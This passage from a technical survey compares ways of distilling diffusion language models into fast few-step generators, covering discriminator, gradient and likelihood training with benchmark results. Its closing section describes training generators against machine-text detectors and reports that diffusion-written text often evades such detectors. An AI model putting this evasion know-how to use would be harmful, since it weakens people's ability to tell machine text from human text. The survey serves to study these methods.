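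The loss uses the student's probabilities directly, so gradients can pass through it to the student. It is linear because it multiplies each probability by a fixed number, so it avoids the error that mixtures cause when a detector's response is nonlinear. Training is still approximate because it treats the partly hidden passage as fixed, even though the student's choices helped produce it.

With 16 steps, the masked student's distance from real text was 0.236, compared with 0.275 for its teacher with 256 steps. With four steps, the student's distance rose to 0.820 and its entropy fell to 4.60, compared with 5.44 for real text. Its perplexity was 20.3, better than the teacher's 22.5, so the collapse would not have been visible from perplexity alone.

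DiDi-Instruct uses a different safeguard. It includes partly complete passages in the student's training, because students trained only to go straight from blanks to finished text tend to lose variety. When Zheng and colleagues removed only this feature, perplexity with eight steps rose above 33,000. Entropy also rose, so in that test the text was incoherent rather than repetitive.

### The gradient and the discriminator compared

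In *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Le Van Kiem, Simsekli and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of student in two ways. Both students learned from the same continuous teacher, which had 170 million parameters, and were trained to match the distribution of real text with noise added.

The first version, Simplex-DMD, keeps the student's output as mixtures of embeddings, so a gradient can pass through it. The gradient comes from two networks rather than a discriminator. One network estimates how to remove noise from real text, the other does the same for the student's text, and the difference between their estimates determines how each vector should change. The second version, Reinforce-DMD, samples real tokens and trains a discriminator to separate noisy student text from noisy real text. It uses the discriminator's score as a reward for REINFORCE,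 with four samples per group, so the student is trained without the discriminator's gradient.

Le Van Kiem and colleagues proved that a perfect match between the noisy distributions implies a perfect match between the texts, provided that all embeddings are different and have the same length. The condition rules out a mixture of tokens that has the same embedding as a real token. If three tokens had the embeddings −1, 0 and 1, an even mixture of the first and last would equal the second.

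The table gives perplexity for passages of 1,024 tokens, with entropy in brackets. In the first two rows, the comparison is at equal entropy.

| Steps | Simplex-DMD (gradient) | Reinforce-DMD (discriminator's score) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.6 (5.44) | 556 (5.44) |
| 16 | 17.0 (5.20) | 68.8 (5.20) |
| 128 | 3.6 (3.82) | 26.9 (5.27) |
| 256 | 2.5 (3.31) | 14.9 (5.00) |

With few steps, the gradient version did far better than REINFORCE. A four-step student has to choose much of the passage while its input is still mostly noise and many tokens are plausible, which is when REINFORCE is least reliable. With many steps, the gradient version collapsed, so the low perplexities in the last two rows don't indicate better text. An entropy of 3.31 corresponds to about 27 equally common tokens, compared with about 150 for an entropy of 5.00.

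Reinforce-DMD also needed a penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities. Without it, entropy fell to almost zero, which means each passage was little more than one repeated token.

### Fast writing without an adversary

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation*, also gave the student a random input but trained it by maximum likelihood. Their method uses the exact sampling procedure behind Gumbel-softmax, in which a model's scores and a set of random numbers together determine each token.

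The teacher is an ordinary language model, GPT-2 Large. For each token of a real text, the method uses a formula to draw random numbers that would have made the teacher choose that token. The student, a masked diffusion model, receives these numbers in place of the blanks and learns to predict the tokens. When it generates text, it receives fresh random numbers for the whole passage at once, so tokens chosen in the same step can fit together.

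On a collection of web text, this lowered perplexity from 38.3 to 34.3 and raised MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.217 to 0.282. On a smaller collection of sentences, perplexity was 79 without distillation and 68 with the random numbers. Ordinary distillation from the same kind of teacher raised it to 96 when the student copied the teacher's probabilities and to 99 when it trained on the teacher's texts.

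*Train the Sampler You Run* (Najafgholizadeh, 2026) uses neither a teacher nor an adversary. A masked model can fill its blanks in many orders, and it is normally trained to predict well in all of them. The paper's loss depends on the average probability of a text over many orders, so it gives more weight to the orders under which the text is most probable. This is still likelihood training, but for the few-step procedure that the model uses to generate text. After this training, LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, produced better text with 16 steps per block than the original model did with 32, according to three language models that scored the output. Two other language models preferred the new text in about 70% of pairs.

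Neither study includes a method with a discriminator in its main comparisons, so they don't settle which approach is better. But diffusion models can clearly be made faster without a discriminator, much as ordinary language models turned out not to need one.

### Size and quality

Methods with a discriminator have been used only on small models. DiDi-Instruct's largest student had 424 million parameters. Its perplexity with 16 steps was 11% lower than its teacher's with 1,024 steps, so the method still worked at that size. Zheng and colleagues expect memory to be a problem for models with billions of parameters, because training has to hold the teacher, the student and the discriminator in memory at once.

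How these students compare with ordinary language models depends on the measure. Simplex-DMD had a perplexity of 54.6 with four steps. OPT-125M, an ordinary model, had a similar perplexity of 52.1 at the same entropy, but needed 1,024 steps to write the same length. However, Hoogeboom and colleagues' best masked student was further from real text than an ordinary model, scoring 0.225 against 0.061 on their distance measure. Zhang and colleagues' student was also far behind an ordinary model of the same size, which had a perplexity of 14.1 and a MAUVE of 0.691.

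### Training against a separate detector

The discriminators in these studies take the same tokens or embeddings as the student, and most started as copies of the teacher. Using a detector that someone else has trained brings back the vocabulary mismatch that GradEscape had to overcome, because that detector was not trained on a continuous student's vectors. Continuous text therefore makes the image method usable among related networks, but not between networks that different people have built.

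*StyleShield* (Zheng, 2026) added a frozen detector's score to the training of a continuous diffusion model that rewrites Chinese text. Removing the score made the text less fluent but hardly changed the evasion rate, so most of the evasion came from ordinary training on pairs of machine and human texts. Diffusion models may also evade some detectors without being trained to do so. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests, detectors designed for ordinary language models missed machine texts much more often when a diffusion model had written them.
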